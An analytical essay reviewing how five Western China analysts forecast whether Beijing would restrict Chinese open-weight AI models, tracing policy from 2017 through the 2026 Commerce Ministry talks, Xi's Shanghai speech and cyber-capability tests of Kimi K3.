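# Western China analysts' forecasts on whether Beijing will close Chinese open AI models

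## The question, the forecasters and Beijing's policy before DeepSeek

Chinese companies publish many of the world's most capable open-weight AI models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of these models, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's output. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Western analysts of China have disagreed about whether the Chinese state will keep allowing such releases. They disagree partly because they have different views of Beijing's interests, and partly because "Beijing closes the models" can describe at least three different events.

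### What publishing weights means

The developer of a closed model instead keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a gradient. Few labs publish their training data and code along with the weights, and many people think a model released without that data and code isn't "open source". As The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out, the same Chinese term covers weights, code, data sets and developer tools, so an official endorsement of "open source" may have little to do with weights.

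A developer cannot take back an open model once others have downloaded it. Alibaba published its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and Singapore's national AI programme later chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. Engineers building on such a model can download the files, train it further on their own data and run the result on whatever machines they like. If Alibaba deleted Qwen3 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, new users would have one fewer place to get it, but Singapore could keep using its copy. The Apache licence is irrevocable by its own terms. Even if it weren't, Alibaba cannot disable the copies remotely and has no list of who holds them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that there is no complete central record of where open models have spread. By contrast, a developer that offers a model through an API can quickly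 cut off a customer's access.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But one well-equipped holder can serve a model to everyone else. A company or government can withhold only models that have not yet been released, so any prediction about closing concerns future releases.

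### Three things "closing" can mean

The first is company closure, in which a developer decides for itself, usually for commercial reasons, to stop publishing weights. The sign would be a new flagship model that customers can use through the company's own service but cannot download, while rivals with comparable models keep publishing their weights. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who edits the DigiChina translation project, thinks business reasons best explain Alibaba's decision in 2026 to offer the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, because this benefits Alibaba's cloud business. Giving models away is expensive, so Chinese companies have reason to close them even without official pressure. Baidu kept its flagship models closed until June 2025, and its founder, Robin Li, called open source "a kind of IQ tax" in remarks that ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* quotes.

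A release ban is a state order not to publish a model's weights, either in China or abroad. A published rule or a written order to a named company would confirm a ban, but Beijing may issue neither. Webster writes that the government can stop releases "through legal or other means", and a private instruction to a chief executive would leave no document for outsiders to find. Without a document, one lab stopping its releases would be very weak evidence of a ban. The best evidence would be credible reporting of an instruction, together with several labs with different business models stopping at about the same time and at about the same level of capability.

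Export control on weights is a narrower measure that requires a company to get permission before it transfers, licenses or deploys model technology abroad. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs China's export controls, which normally leave a written record: an announcement or a new entry in the ministry's catalogue of restricted technologies, then licences granted or refused. In August 2020, for example, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, MOFCOM and the science ministry added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. The export control proposal of October 2026 belongs in this category.

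An export rule can have much the same effect as a ban, though. Nobody has a good way to keep a freely downloadable file inside a country, so a lab that cannot get a licence may have to give up public release. Judging the forecasts therefore requires checking separately whether a rule exists and whether it stopped a lab from publishing weights it wanted to release. A forecaster who expected a ban should get no credit if a company closed a model to make money. A new licensing rule doesn't by itself refute a forecaster who said Beijing would keep tolerating open releases, because that depends on how the ministry uses the rule.

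### The five analysts

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Carnegie's profile of him lists him as a senior fellow and co-director of its U.S.-China AI Initiative. He lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a journalist, according to Carnegie. Of the five, he most directly studies how Chinese officials arrive at AI rules.

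Jordan Schneider founded and hosts ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. It takes advertising, and the early 2025 essay that quotes Robin Li included an appeal for sponsors. As a media business, ChinaTalk benefits from interest in the question, but it doesn't obviously gain more from one answer than another.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has disclosed there that he led GitHub's global expansion strategy, worked at the Chinese open-source database company PingCAP and advised Kyligence, another Chinese open-source startup. He also founded an investment firm, Interconnected Capital. Because of this background, he knows Chinese developers better than most policy analysts do, but his career has also been tied to open source and he may have a financial interest in its success.

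Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI into English. In his academic work, he argues that great powers gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. Someone who holds that view will tend to notice how open models help adoption.

Paul Triolo is a partner and technology policy lead at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he helps clients with political and regulatory matters in China, according to the DGA Group's *Paul Triolo* profile. ISIG's *Paul Triolo* profile also lists him as client lead for several AI companies, some of which develop their own models or other intellectual property. Neither profile names these clients, so readers cannot tell which of his opinions concern their interests. He also takes part in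 unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo* page, and he helped translate the 2017 plan that began China's AI policy.

### Open source in Chinese policy, 2017 to 2024

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 with four basic principles. The fourth, translated as "Open-Source and Open" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is a phrase officials still use. The text under that heading calls for open-source sharing, joint innovation between industry, universities and research institutes, the exchange of technology between the military and civilian sectors, and participation in AI research and governance worldwide. It doesn't mention model weights. The drafters finished shortly after Google researchers published the paper behind today's language models, and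 Webster says they could not have known what it would lead to. The Strategist found that in state media before late 2022, the slogan referred to such things as cloud computing and data sets. The plan also demands "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI, so officials could quote it just as easily to support restricting weights as publishing them.

Xu dates the government's embrace of open source to 2021, which is too late, though he is largely right about what drove open source before then. He argues in Interconnected that it grew out of the needs of companies such as Alibaba and the enthusiasm of volunteers, and that the bureaucrats followed. ChinaTalk, however, describes a government push in the early 2000s, including a home-grown "Red Flag Linux", to limit the hold of Microsoft Windows. The think tank MERICS (2021) lists ministry officials backing the cloud platform OpenStack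 in December 2014 and a State Council plan that encouraged open-source research units in December 2016. Xu himself, in a 2020 post on Interconnected, quoted a 2016 software plan in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) called for an open-source ecosystem.

The ministry became more closely involved in 2020, when it sought a domestic host for open-source code. Most Chinese developers kept their work on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In July, MIIT announced that Gitee had won its tender for an "independent, open source hosting platform", according to CnTechPost's *China builds code hosting platform with Gitee to replace GitHub* (2020). Gitee was seven years old and had more than 5 million developers. The winning consortium had ten members, including Huawei and several universities. The South China Morning Post called Gitee a "plan B" in case American sanctions cut China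 off from GitHub, a reasonable worry a year after Washington had blacklisted Huawei. According to ChinaTalk, the government also wanted an alternative because it had struggled to censor GitHub.

Xu recalls that notable Chinese projects put a second copy on Gitee to comply, but most of the activity stayed on GitHub. In 2022, Gitee made existing public projects private and said it would reopen each one after a manual review. According to the South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code*, the platform gave no specific reason and said only that it was "forced out of necessity". Outsiders cannot show that an official ordered this, but the episode is the nearest thing to a precedent for a sudden closing of open technology in China. It left no public rule behind, and a release ban would be hard to confirm for the same reason.

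MIIT made its most detailed statement on the subject in its software plan for 2021 to 2025, released on 30 November 2021. Xu wrote in Interconnected that the document used the term "open source" 27 times, and he has repeated the figure since. The figure seems to come from the ministry's own explainer of the plan, China Electronics News' *《“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划》解读* (2021), which uses the term exactly 27 times. The explainer also names Huawei's OpenHarmony operating system, which Xu says the guidance singled out but which the plan does not mention. The plan itself, MIIT's *“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划*, uses the term more than 40 times, so Xu's error understates official interest and doesn't undermine his point.

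The ministry set a target of two or three open-source communities with international influence and more than ten high-quality projects by 2025, and it promised code-hosting platforms, foundations and training. It included AI among the fields in which leading companies should start open-source projects, alongside others such as operating systems and cloud computing. ChinaTalk's remark that top-level plans discussed open source but "not AI specifically" is therefore a little too strong. The ministry was responding to China's dependence on foreign technology. According to the explainer, China had too little command of the underlying technology, and the plan calls for security checks on open-source code and for licences that fit Chinese law. Officials valued open source as a way to make Chinese software stronger and safer from sanctions. They hadn't yet had to decide whether they would still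 value it when China was the one giving away advanced technology.

By October 2023, Beijing was also using open-source AI in its diplomacy. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative promoted it as part of an equal right to develop the technology, which Meinhardt and colleagues call an implicit contrast with American export controls. They report that the state mostly helped the labs indirectly, by creating favourable conditions such as a large pool of trained engineers, and that DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with limited direct state support, if any.

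### What the Cyberspace Administration registers

Before 2025, Chinese AI companies faced one real checkpoint, which applied to public services. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers the public in China a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This covers any general chatbot. The company applies through its provincial cyberspace office and submits a self-assessment, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

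On paper the review is mostly about content. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 sets the pass marks. Reviewers select at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses every political question. The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. None of the pass marks concerns a model's ability to write malware or break into a computer.

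The system also does not directly address model weights. Uploading a model to Hugging Face does not amount to running a chatbot for the Chinese public, and the Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not serve that public. If a second company in China builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model, it has to register, and the 2024 document requires it to use a foundation model that has itself been registered. These rules do not bind a company in Jakarta or São Paulo. Webster notes that Chinese models have a degree of political discipline in the weights themselves, so some of the censorship remains in the downloaded model, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train it out. ChinaTalk observed in early 2025 that China's generative AI regulations had no specific guidance for open-source providers. Labs could publish without asking the CAC for a release permit, and a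 government that wanted to stop them would have to write a new rule, stretch an old one or tell them privately to stop.

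## Forecasts made in 2025 and how they fared that year

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Five days later, Jordan Schneider published an interview in which he predicted that Beijing would turn against such releases as models became more dangerous. Kevin Xu made the opposing case that openness has deep roots among Chinese developers and benefits their companies, though he was much less sure what the government would do. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, made the clearest of the other forecasts.

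### Schneider's argument

In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, doubted that DeepSeek would stay open. He expected the company's employees and the Chinese government to start questioning its openness as AI systems became more capable. Schneider called this his "base case too".

He reasoned that an open model gives its abilities to anyone who downloads it. He thought the models of January 2025 were "fine, cute, and fun", but that later ones might let one person damage critical infrastructure before anybody had hardened it. "China does not let civilians buy guns," he said, in remarks that ChinaTalk quoted soon afterwards. He argued that once open models become "weapons-grade" and one person can turn off a city's lights, the Communist Party won't let them spread without control. He thought Western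 governments would feel the same way.

Schneider also argued that Beijing's past support for open source is a poor guide to how it will treat open AI models. Chinese industry had rallied around RISC-V, an open standard for designing chips, but using it instead of Arm's proprietary alternative does not threaten social stability. He did not think existing rules would catch dangerous models, since a model can answer questions about Tiananmen as the censors wish and still be able to attack a power grid.

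The gun comparison shows how officials could sincerely support open source and still stop some releases, but it is a weaker guide to what they would do. Police can seize guns after a sale, but nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so Beijing would have to act beforehand, on an estimate of what the model could do. A ban on Chinese releases also wouldn't protect Chinese cities from an equally capable open model published elsewhere. Officials also have milder options, such as testing models for hacking ability or delaying a release while power companies fix their software.

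About a week later, in the interview with Xu, Schneider told ChinaTalk listeners to expect "more controls on what is and isn't allowed to be released" once models got more powerful. He was predicting that Beijing will restrict open models if they reach a certain level of danger. A release ban would fulfil that prediction, but so would an export licence or a compulsory safety test. He gave no date or probability, though he offered some probabilities in 2026, and he didn't say how to measure "more powerful".

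### Big-company money and DeepSeek's independence

Schneider also saw a way for DeepSeek to close its models without an order from the state. In early 2025 the lab had no outside investors, government contracts or popular consumer app. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that a shortage of advanced chips, not money, was holding it back. In a note for ChinaTalk, Schneider expected ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to "come knocking" with far more computing power than DeepSeek had. He thought a deal like OpenAI's with Microsoft could bring DeepSeek to the frontier but also break up its team. He ended by asking whether the offer would pull the lab away from its open-source ideals.

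In this case DeepSeek itself would be closing its models, and it isn't obvious that the money would lead it to do so. Alibaba published its Qwen models and earned money from the cloud services it sold alongside them, so a partner like Alibaba might have been happy for DeepSeek to keep publishing.

Xu guessed that DeepSeek had a good chance of keeping its structure for "at least another year or two", because Liang's hedge fund could pay for the research. He thought looser American export controls were the most likely thing to change this. If Nvidia's best chips became available, DeepSeek would want to buy them quickly and would need a rich partner or outside investors. Schneider replied that big technology companies and even local governments in China already had plenty of chips, so a partnership could tempt Liang whatever the US government did.

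### Xu's case for lasting openness

Xu set out his main argument in June 2025, in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. Most Chinese labs were behind when ChatGPT appeared, and they gave their models away to catch up and weaken the leader's hold on the market, as followers have long done with other technologies. Meta had published its Llama models for the same reason. Xu thought the Chinese labs' defensive decision had then become self-reinforcing. A lab with corporate backing can attract better researchers by paying industry salaries and letting them publish, and outside developers improve the models it releases.

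Chinese universities strengthen the effect. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, requires researchers who want to advance to spend time at companies it has invested in. According to Xu, American academics usually move into industry for high pay or venture capital, while in China, where purely financial venture capital has mostly disappeared, the promotion system is a bigger reason for the move. Academics share their research by default and bring that habit to the labs.

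He called the idea that Beijing would force its companies to pool their resources a "dumb" hot take, arguing that rivalry between the labs drives their progress. His example was Alibaba, whose AI team cancelled its New Year holidays after R1 came out and slept at the office until it had a competing model. That model was Qwen2.5-Max, released on 28 January. The example is awkward in an essay on openness because it shows that competition can speed up a release without making it open. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max through its chatbot and API but did not publish the weights, as IntuitionLabs notes.

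Xu restated his case in March 2026 in a long history for Interconnected. He traces Chinese open source to Alibaba's 2008 decision to replace its expensive IBM, Oracle and EMC systems. The company spent up to a billion yuan a year on the project and switched off its last IBM minicomputer in 2013. A year later, volunteers founded Kaiyuanshe, the "Open Source Society", which taught Chinese programmers how to run projects that people elsewhere would join. When the authorities tried to block GitHub, developers protested so strongly that the site survived. Huawei fits this history less well, because it began publishing its operating systems and AI software in earnest only after Washington blacklisted it in 2019, and it helped start an open-source foundation with government backing.

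For AI models, though, independent sources support Xu's view that the state did not lead. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that Beijing gave models and applications less direct support than it gave chips. DeepSeek received political recognition only after its V3 model had succeeded, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

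This history is limited evidence about the future, because officials can stop something they didn't start, as they did when they destroyed China's private tutoring industry in 2021. The developers' role matters mainly because it makes closing the models more damaging. Xu told ChinaTalk that many engineers will accept lower pay to work openly, so a lab that had to stop publishing might lose some of its best people. His catch-up argument also has a limit, since a company that gives models away because it's behind has less reason to do so once it leads. Xu himself wrote that open source was "not inevitable".

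He didn't really answer Schneider's point about dangerous models, either. Beijing could forbid labs to publish weights and still leave them competing with one another. When Schneider asked what the government's attention would mean for open-source AI, Xu said, "I honestly have no idea." He said officials had so far been very favourable, partly because open source gave China influence abroad. He added that DeepSeek would help the industry ministry claim it had met its target for well-known projects. But he thought the state might interfere too much with a lab that was working well.

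### Sheehan, Ding, Triolo and Lambert

In *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer argue that the party loosens its rules when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. Officials cracked down on technology companies from 2020, when they believed China had largely caught up in AI and the economy was recovering well from the pandemic. After ChatGPT embarrassed them and growth slowed, they softened their draft rules on generative AI within three months.

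DeepSeek made this pattern harder to apply because it restored Beijing's confidence while the economy was still weak. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Sheehan and Singer thought that officials might impose more controls if the economy improved, but they were writing about control in general and made no forecast about whether Beijing would close the models. They discussed open models mainly as a help to growth, because provinces that could never afford to train a frontier model can adapt a free one.

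Jeffrey Ding's newsletter covered DeepSeek's openness in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu's translation and analysis of a commentary from the Beijing Cultural Review, an influential Chinese journal. The journal's editors praised DeepSeek for making AI cheap enough to run locally in schools, hospitals and factories. Ding thought some of their comparisons "overly crude" and did not predict what the state would do.

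Ding's academic theory holds that a country gains most from spreading a technology through its economy. If so, free model weights are valuable even when they don't help the country invent anything, because a hospital or factory can adapt a model without paying for its training. A government that accepted this would have a good reason to leave weights open. But published weights spread just as easily through rival economies, and a government could try to share models at home while restricting them abroad. The theory describes what would benefit China, and Ding did not use it to forecast Beijing's choice.

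Some Chinese writers saw foreign adoption as a benefit. In *China's AI Gambit*, the robotics researcher Liu argued in June 2025 that open-source releases would win early users overseas, and that China could then set the standards everyone else followed. He based this strategy on the American government's promotion of the internet's basic protocols in the 1980s. Liu was advising Beijing and did not speak for it, but his argument gives officials a strategic reason to tolerate the foreign copies that an export control would try to prevent.

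For Paul Triolo, there is no identifiable 2025 forecast on whether Beijing would restrict weights, so he has nothing to score for that year.

Lambert was more definite in *On China's open source AI trajectory*, published in late summer in his newsletter Interconnects, which is unrelated to Xu's Interconnected. He expected China to "double down" on open models and to extend its lead over American ones in 2026 and beyond. He campaigns for more American investment in open models, and a growing Chinese lead helps that cause. Still, he recalled the crackdown of 2020, said AI was "not immune" to another, and doubted that even true China experts could confidently predict how local officials would treat open models. He also warned that if Beijing decided to keep the models open, little might appear to change from outside.

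### What happened in 2025

Chinese labs published far more than they withheld. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) concluded that nearly every notable Chinese model of the year was open, and that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. These were among the main releases:

| Month in 2025 | Developer and model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek-R1 | Open |
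| January | Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| April | Alibaba, Qwen3 | Open |
| June | MiniMax-M1 | Open |
| June | Baidu, ERNIE 4.5 | Open |
| July | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | Open |
| July | Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | Open |
| October | MiniMax-M2 | Open |
| November | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Open |

Baidu's change was the most striking, given its founder's contempt for open source. The company announced in February that it would open ERNIE 4.5, as Peng reported in the newsletter Recode China AI, and published the weights at the end of June. Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters, or individual weights, and Willison (2026) notes in *Kimi K2.5* that the November version added reasoning. So the labs' open releases included large, current models. The main exception was ByteDance, which Xu called an "interesting hold out".

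New labs also caught up quickly. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote in November that many Chinese companies had roughly matched the best open models in only about six months, and that some had started building their own models only after DeepSeek's success. This fits Xu's argument that openness helps followers, although it doesn't show how much of their progress came from borrowing.

Officials encouraged the trend. Premier Li Qiang had invited Liang to a symposium in January. Lambert says that Li directly supported open-source models in March, but in the Wall Street Journal passage he quotes, Li promises support for AI applications and hardware, and the state's main economic planning body says it wants to develop a system of open-source models. In late August, the State Council released its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI throughout the economy. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that the plan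 treated open models as geostrategic assets. Beijing's city government had its own AI Plus plan, which encouraged large open-source models and called for three to five advanced base models by the end of the year.

The state also tightened its control over people who build AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they might know state secrets. This was odd, since DeepSeek was publishing its models and much of its method at the same time. Officials probably valued the team and its unpublished knowledge more than any one set of weights. The episode also shows that they could interfere with a leading lab without stopping its releases.

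Foreign developers adopted the models in large numbers. AI-Radar's *The "Open-Weight" Strategy Challenging Silicio Valley* describes a study from MIT and Hugging Face, which found that Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1% of downloads worldwide in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.86% for American ones. China had never led before. The margin was small, and downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company may download the same model many times while another serves thousands of customers from a single copy.

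Usage figures support the same conclusion. Chinese open models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models, rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). An increase that large is hard to dismiss, even though OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, many of whom use only ChatGPT or another company's app.

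### Scoring the forecasts

Lambert did best on the direction of policy. The AI Plus plan and the autumn releases fit his forecast, but the plan already existed when he made it, and only a few months of 2025 remained. Most of his forecast concerned later years.

Xu was right that DeepSeek could stay independent for at least a year. Baptista reported in *A year on from DeepSeek shock* (February 2026) that Liang's hedge fund still owned the lab and that it faced no pressure from outside investors, so the takeover by big-company money that Schneider had worried about hadn't happened. Xu's warning about export controls was barely tested, because President Trump announced only in December that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Beijing didn't force the labs to pool their resources, and they kept competing. The state also left the weights alone, but Xu hadn't predicted that, having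 said he didn't know what it would do.

Beijing had not banned open releases by the end of 2025, and none of the analysts here had predicted that it would. Brundage came closest when he said he didn't believe DeepSeek's openness would continue, but he gave no date and tied the change to more capable systems.

Schneider's forecast is harder to score because its condition wasn't met. He predicted that Beijing would restrict a model capable of blacking out a city, but there is no sign that any open model of 2025 could do that for an ordinary user. Both he and someone who thought Beijing would tolerate even such a model would therefore have expected no ban that year, so the year's events can't show which view is correct.

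Events in 2025 did count against a broader claim that Schneider made alongside his argument about weapons. He said that Xi's China would dislike losing control over what people did with AI, and he was "skeptical" that it would let models "run wild in everyone's computers". But people could already use models with much of this freedom in 2025, and Beijing tolerated it. Xu had found that DeepSeek's models behaved very differently on his laptop than on the company's website, where much of the censorship happened. Sheehan and Singer suggest that Beijing tolerated this partly because a chatbot's answer reaches one person at a time, so a forbidden answer threatens the party less than a viral post does. If officials do restrict weights, they are more likely to do so because they fear cyberattacks than because they fear uncensored conversation.

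By December, other researchers also thought that Beijing's support depended on what the models did. Meinhardt and colleagues warned that there was no guarantee it would continue, and The Decoder, in its account of their brief, mentioned a serious AI incident as one possible reason for a change. An incident would be easier to recognise than Schneider's "weapons-grade" threshold. He never defined it, so if Chinese models stayed open, he could always say that they weren't dangerous enough yet. A fair test would need outside evaluators to show that an open Chinese model could carry out a serious attack on infrastructure with little human help. If Chinese labs then kept publishing models of that strength for a year, with no new rule and no credible report of a private instruction, Schneider would have been wrong.

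## Forecasts from April to August 2026, as labs closed some models and Mythos raised the stakes

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese labs were starting to close their best models because they needed the money. It cited Alibaba, which had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as cloud services, and the Beijing startup Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. Baidu had opened ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 but was offering ERNIE 5.0 only as a closed model. Chinese labs had far less investment than their American rivals. Gulf investors, for instance, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected Beijing to do little about the trend and said it would be "very surprised" if the state paid the billions that open models needed.

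### The Qwen reversal

Alibaba at first behaved as ChinaTalk expected. In May it released Qwen3.7-Max only through its API. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously* attributed this to the cost of training. Alibaba had last released an open flagship in February, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*. The change was smaller than it seemed, because Alibaba had never published the weights of a Max model and was still publishing smaller Qwen 3.6 models in April.

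Other labs kept their best models open. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights, which total 1.56 terabytes, appeared that day. Alibaba changed course and said on 19 July that Qwen 3.8 would be open. On 12 August it published the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, which Qwen's GitHub page presents as its first open Max-class model.

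So ChinaTalk's April forecast was wrong about several of the most important models within four months. It was right that the labs needed revenue, and their new licences reflect this. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Alibaba set a similar condition with a $50 million threshold, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. This arrangement suits a lab that is short of chips, which, as Webster points out, struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. The lab can let better-equipped companies do the serving and ask for a share. It's too early to know whether those fees will pay for training.

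The Strategist describes Xi Jinping's call for openness on 17 July as the likely reason for Alibaba's reversal. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* attributes it to rivals winning market share with cheap open models. The timing fits both explanations, because Moonshot launched K3 the day before Xi spoke.

Alibaba's cloud business doesn't help much in predicting whether the company will close its models. Jordan Schneider argued in July that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have little economic reason to give models away because they don't sell something else, such as chips, that free models would make more valuable. Alibaba does sell such a product, cloud services, yet it closed its flagships that spring while the startups published theirs. Webster, by contrast, thinks the cloud business is the most likely reason Alibaba closed its strongest Qwen 3.6 model.

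DeepSeek took the outside money that Schneider had wondered about in early 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang put the round at about 50 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion, with Tencent and a national AI fund among the investors. Liang Wenfeng himself invested 20 billion yuan to keep control. DeepSeek's V4 model was nevertheless open. The national fund's stake weakens ChinaTalk's assumption that Beijing wouldn't pay, although investing in one lab is very different from subsidizing open models.

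### The Commerce Ministry's July talks

By then Beijing also had a security reason to think about open weights. In April, Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to trusted organisations so that they could fix their software first.

Reuters reported in early July that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The story, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. MOFCOM led the meetings, which the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. The talks covered limits on both closed and open models, which might apply only to future releases. Officials also raised the idea of making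 leaks of AI technology a national security offence. They hadn't settled the scope of the restrictions, and it wasn't clear that any would follow.

The inclusion of closed models suggests that the ministry was not mainly worried about what people might do with downloaded weights. Two of the sources did say that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, because they feared Washington would use an American model against China. That fear is a reason to hold on to Chinese technology, but it doesn't show that officials had come to see Chinese models as dangerous.

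Some analysts went beyond what Reuters had reported. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the ministry's options went as far as barring public release. Aqib Zakaria also attributed that idea to Beijing in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios published on 18 July. Reuters had attributed it to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to users inside China for the most sensitive frontier models. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the proposal some standing but doesn't make it the ministry's plan.

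Matt Sheehan focused on MOFCOM's involvement in the talks. In *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode that shares its title with the scenarios, he noted that the CAC is the main AI regulator and that MOFCOM does not test models. He thought MOFCOM might be creating a veto over future deals, as it had with TikTok's algorithm, or trying to win a role in model releases. The veto motive is plausible because Beijing had recently forced Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI startup. On this reading, the talks pointed towards export control on weights, and MOFCOM's interest is weak evidence of whether the CAC would stop a release on safety grounds.

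### Xi's speech and its readers

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, his first in-person appearance there. Kevin Xu had expected the speech to give the clearest signal of official policy and to say something about open source. Xi mentioned it in one line, calling on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, took this as a restatement of existing policy, since Xi's 2023 governance initiative contained a very similar line, and concluded that China was "not going to close up tomorrow". But he would have expected more or stronger endorsements from a fully committed leadership, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and Xi aimed much of the speech at foreign governments. He was also struck that Xi ended by quoting an ancient saying that a wise man "adapts to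 changes" and then calling for better measures against "loss of control". He took this as a hint that the policy could change if the technology did, but warned that he might be over-reading it and that "loss of control" has several meanings in Chinese policy.

Other specialists mostly agreed that Xi had kept his options open. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing wasn't ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Schneider compared the speech to Xi's defence of free trade at Davos in 2017, shortly before Beijing began a campaign of economic pressure on South Korea. The Strategist pointed to a statement from the chair of the conference's governance meeting, which asked governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property. That would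 let companies close their models without any change in state policy.

The Strategist also summarised Sheehan as saying that open source has too many political advantages for the party to drop it. His remarks to ChinaTalk, a few days before the speech, were more qualified. He was "personally skeptical" that Beijing would impose wide controls, partly because openness had been "a very beneficial global political narrative for the CCP" in contrast to American restrictions. But he added that in an extreme situation the party would put its core interests ahead of diplomatic language. If it did restrict open models, he expected it to avoid a total shutoff, so that it could say it would still share them after some security checks.

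Sheehan described how such a delay might work. The CAC would first add hacking tests to its existing review. It had already made MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code. If a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, the government would get access first, then companies, and eventually the public would get the weights. Xu also expected a delay while banks and public infrastructure fixed their systems.

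Paul Triolo attended the conference and discussed it in the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026). The conversation covered Washington's options for shutting out Chinese open models but did not settle which Chinese agency is really responsible for AI safety. Sheehan's forecast depends on that agency being the CAC. Neither Triolo nor Jeffrey Ding has an identifiable forecast from these months about whether Beijing would close the models.

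### What Kimi K3 could do

British and American government testers released the first version of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot published K3's weights. They gave K3 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

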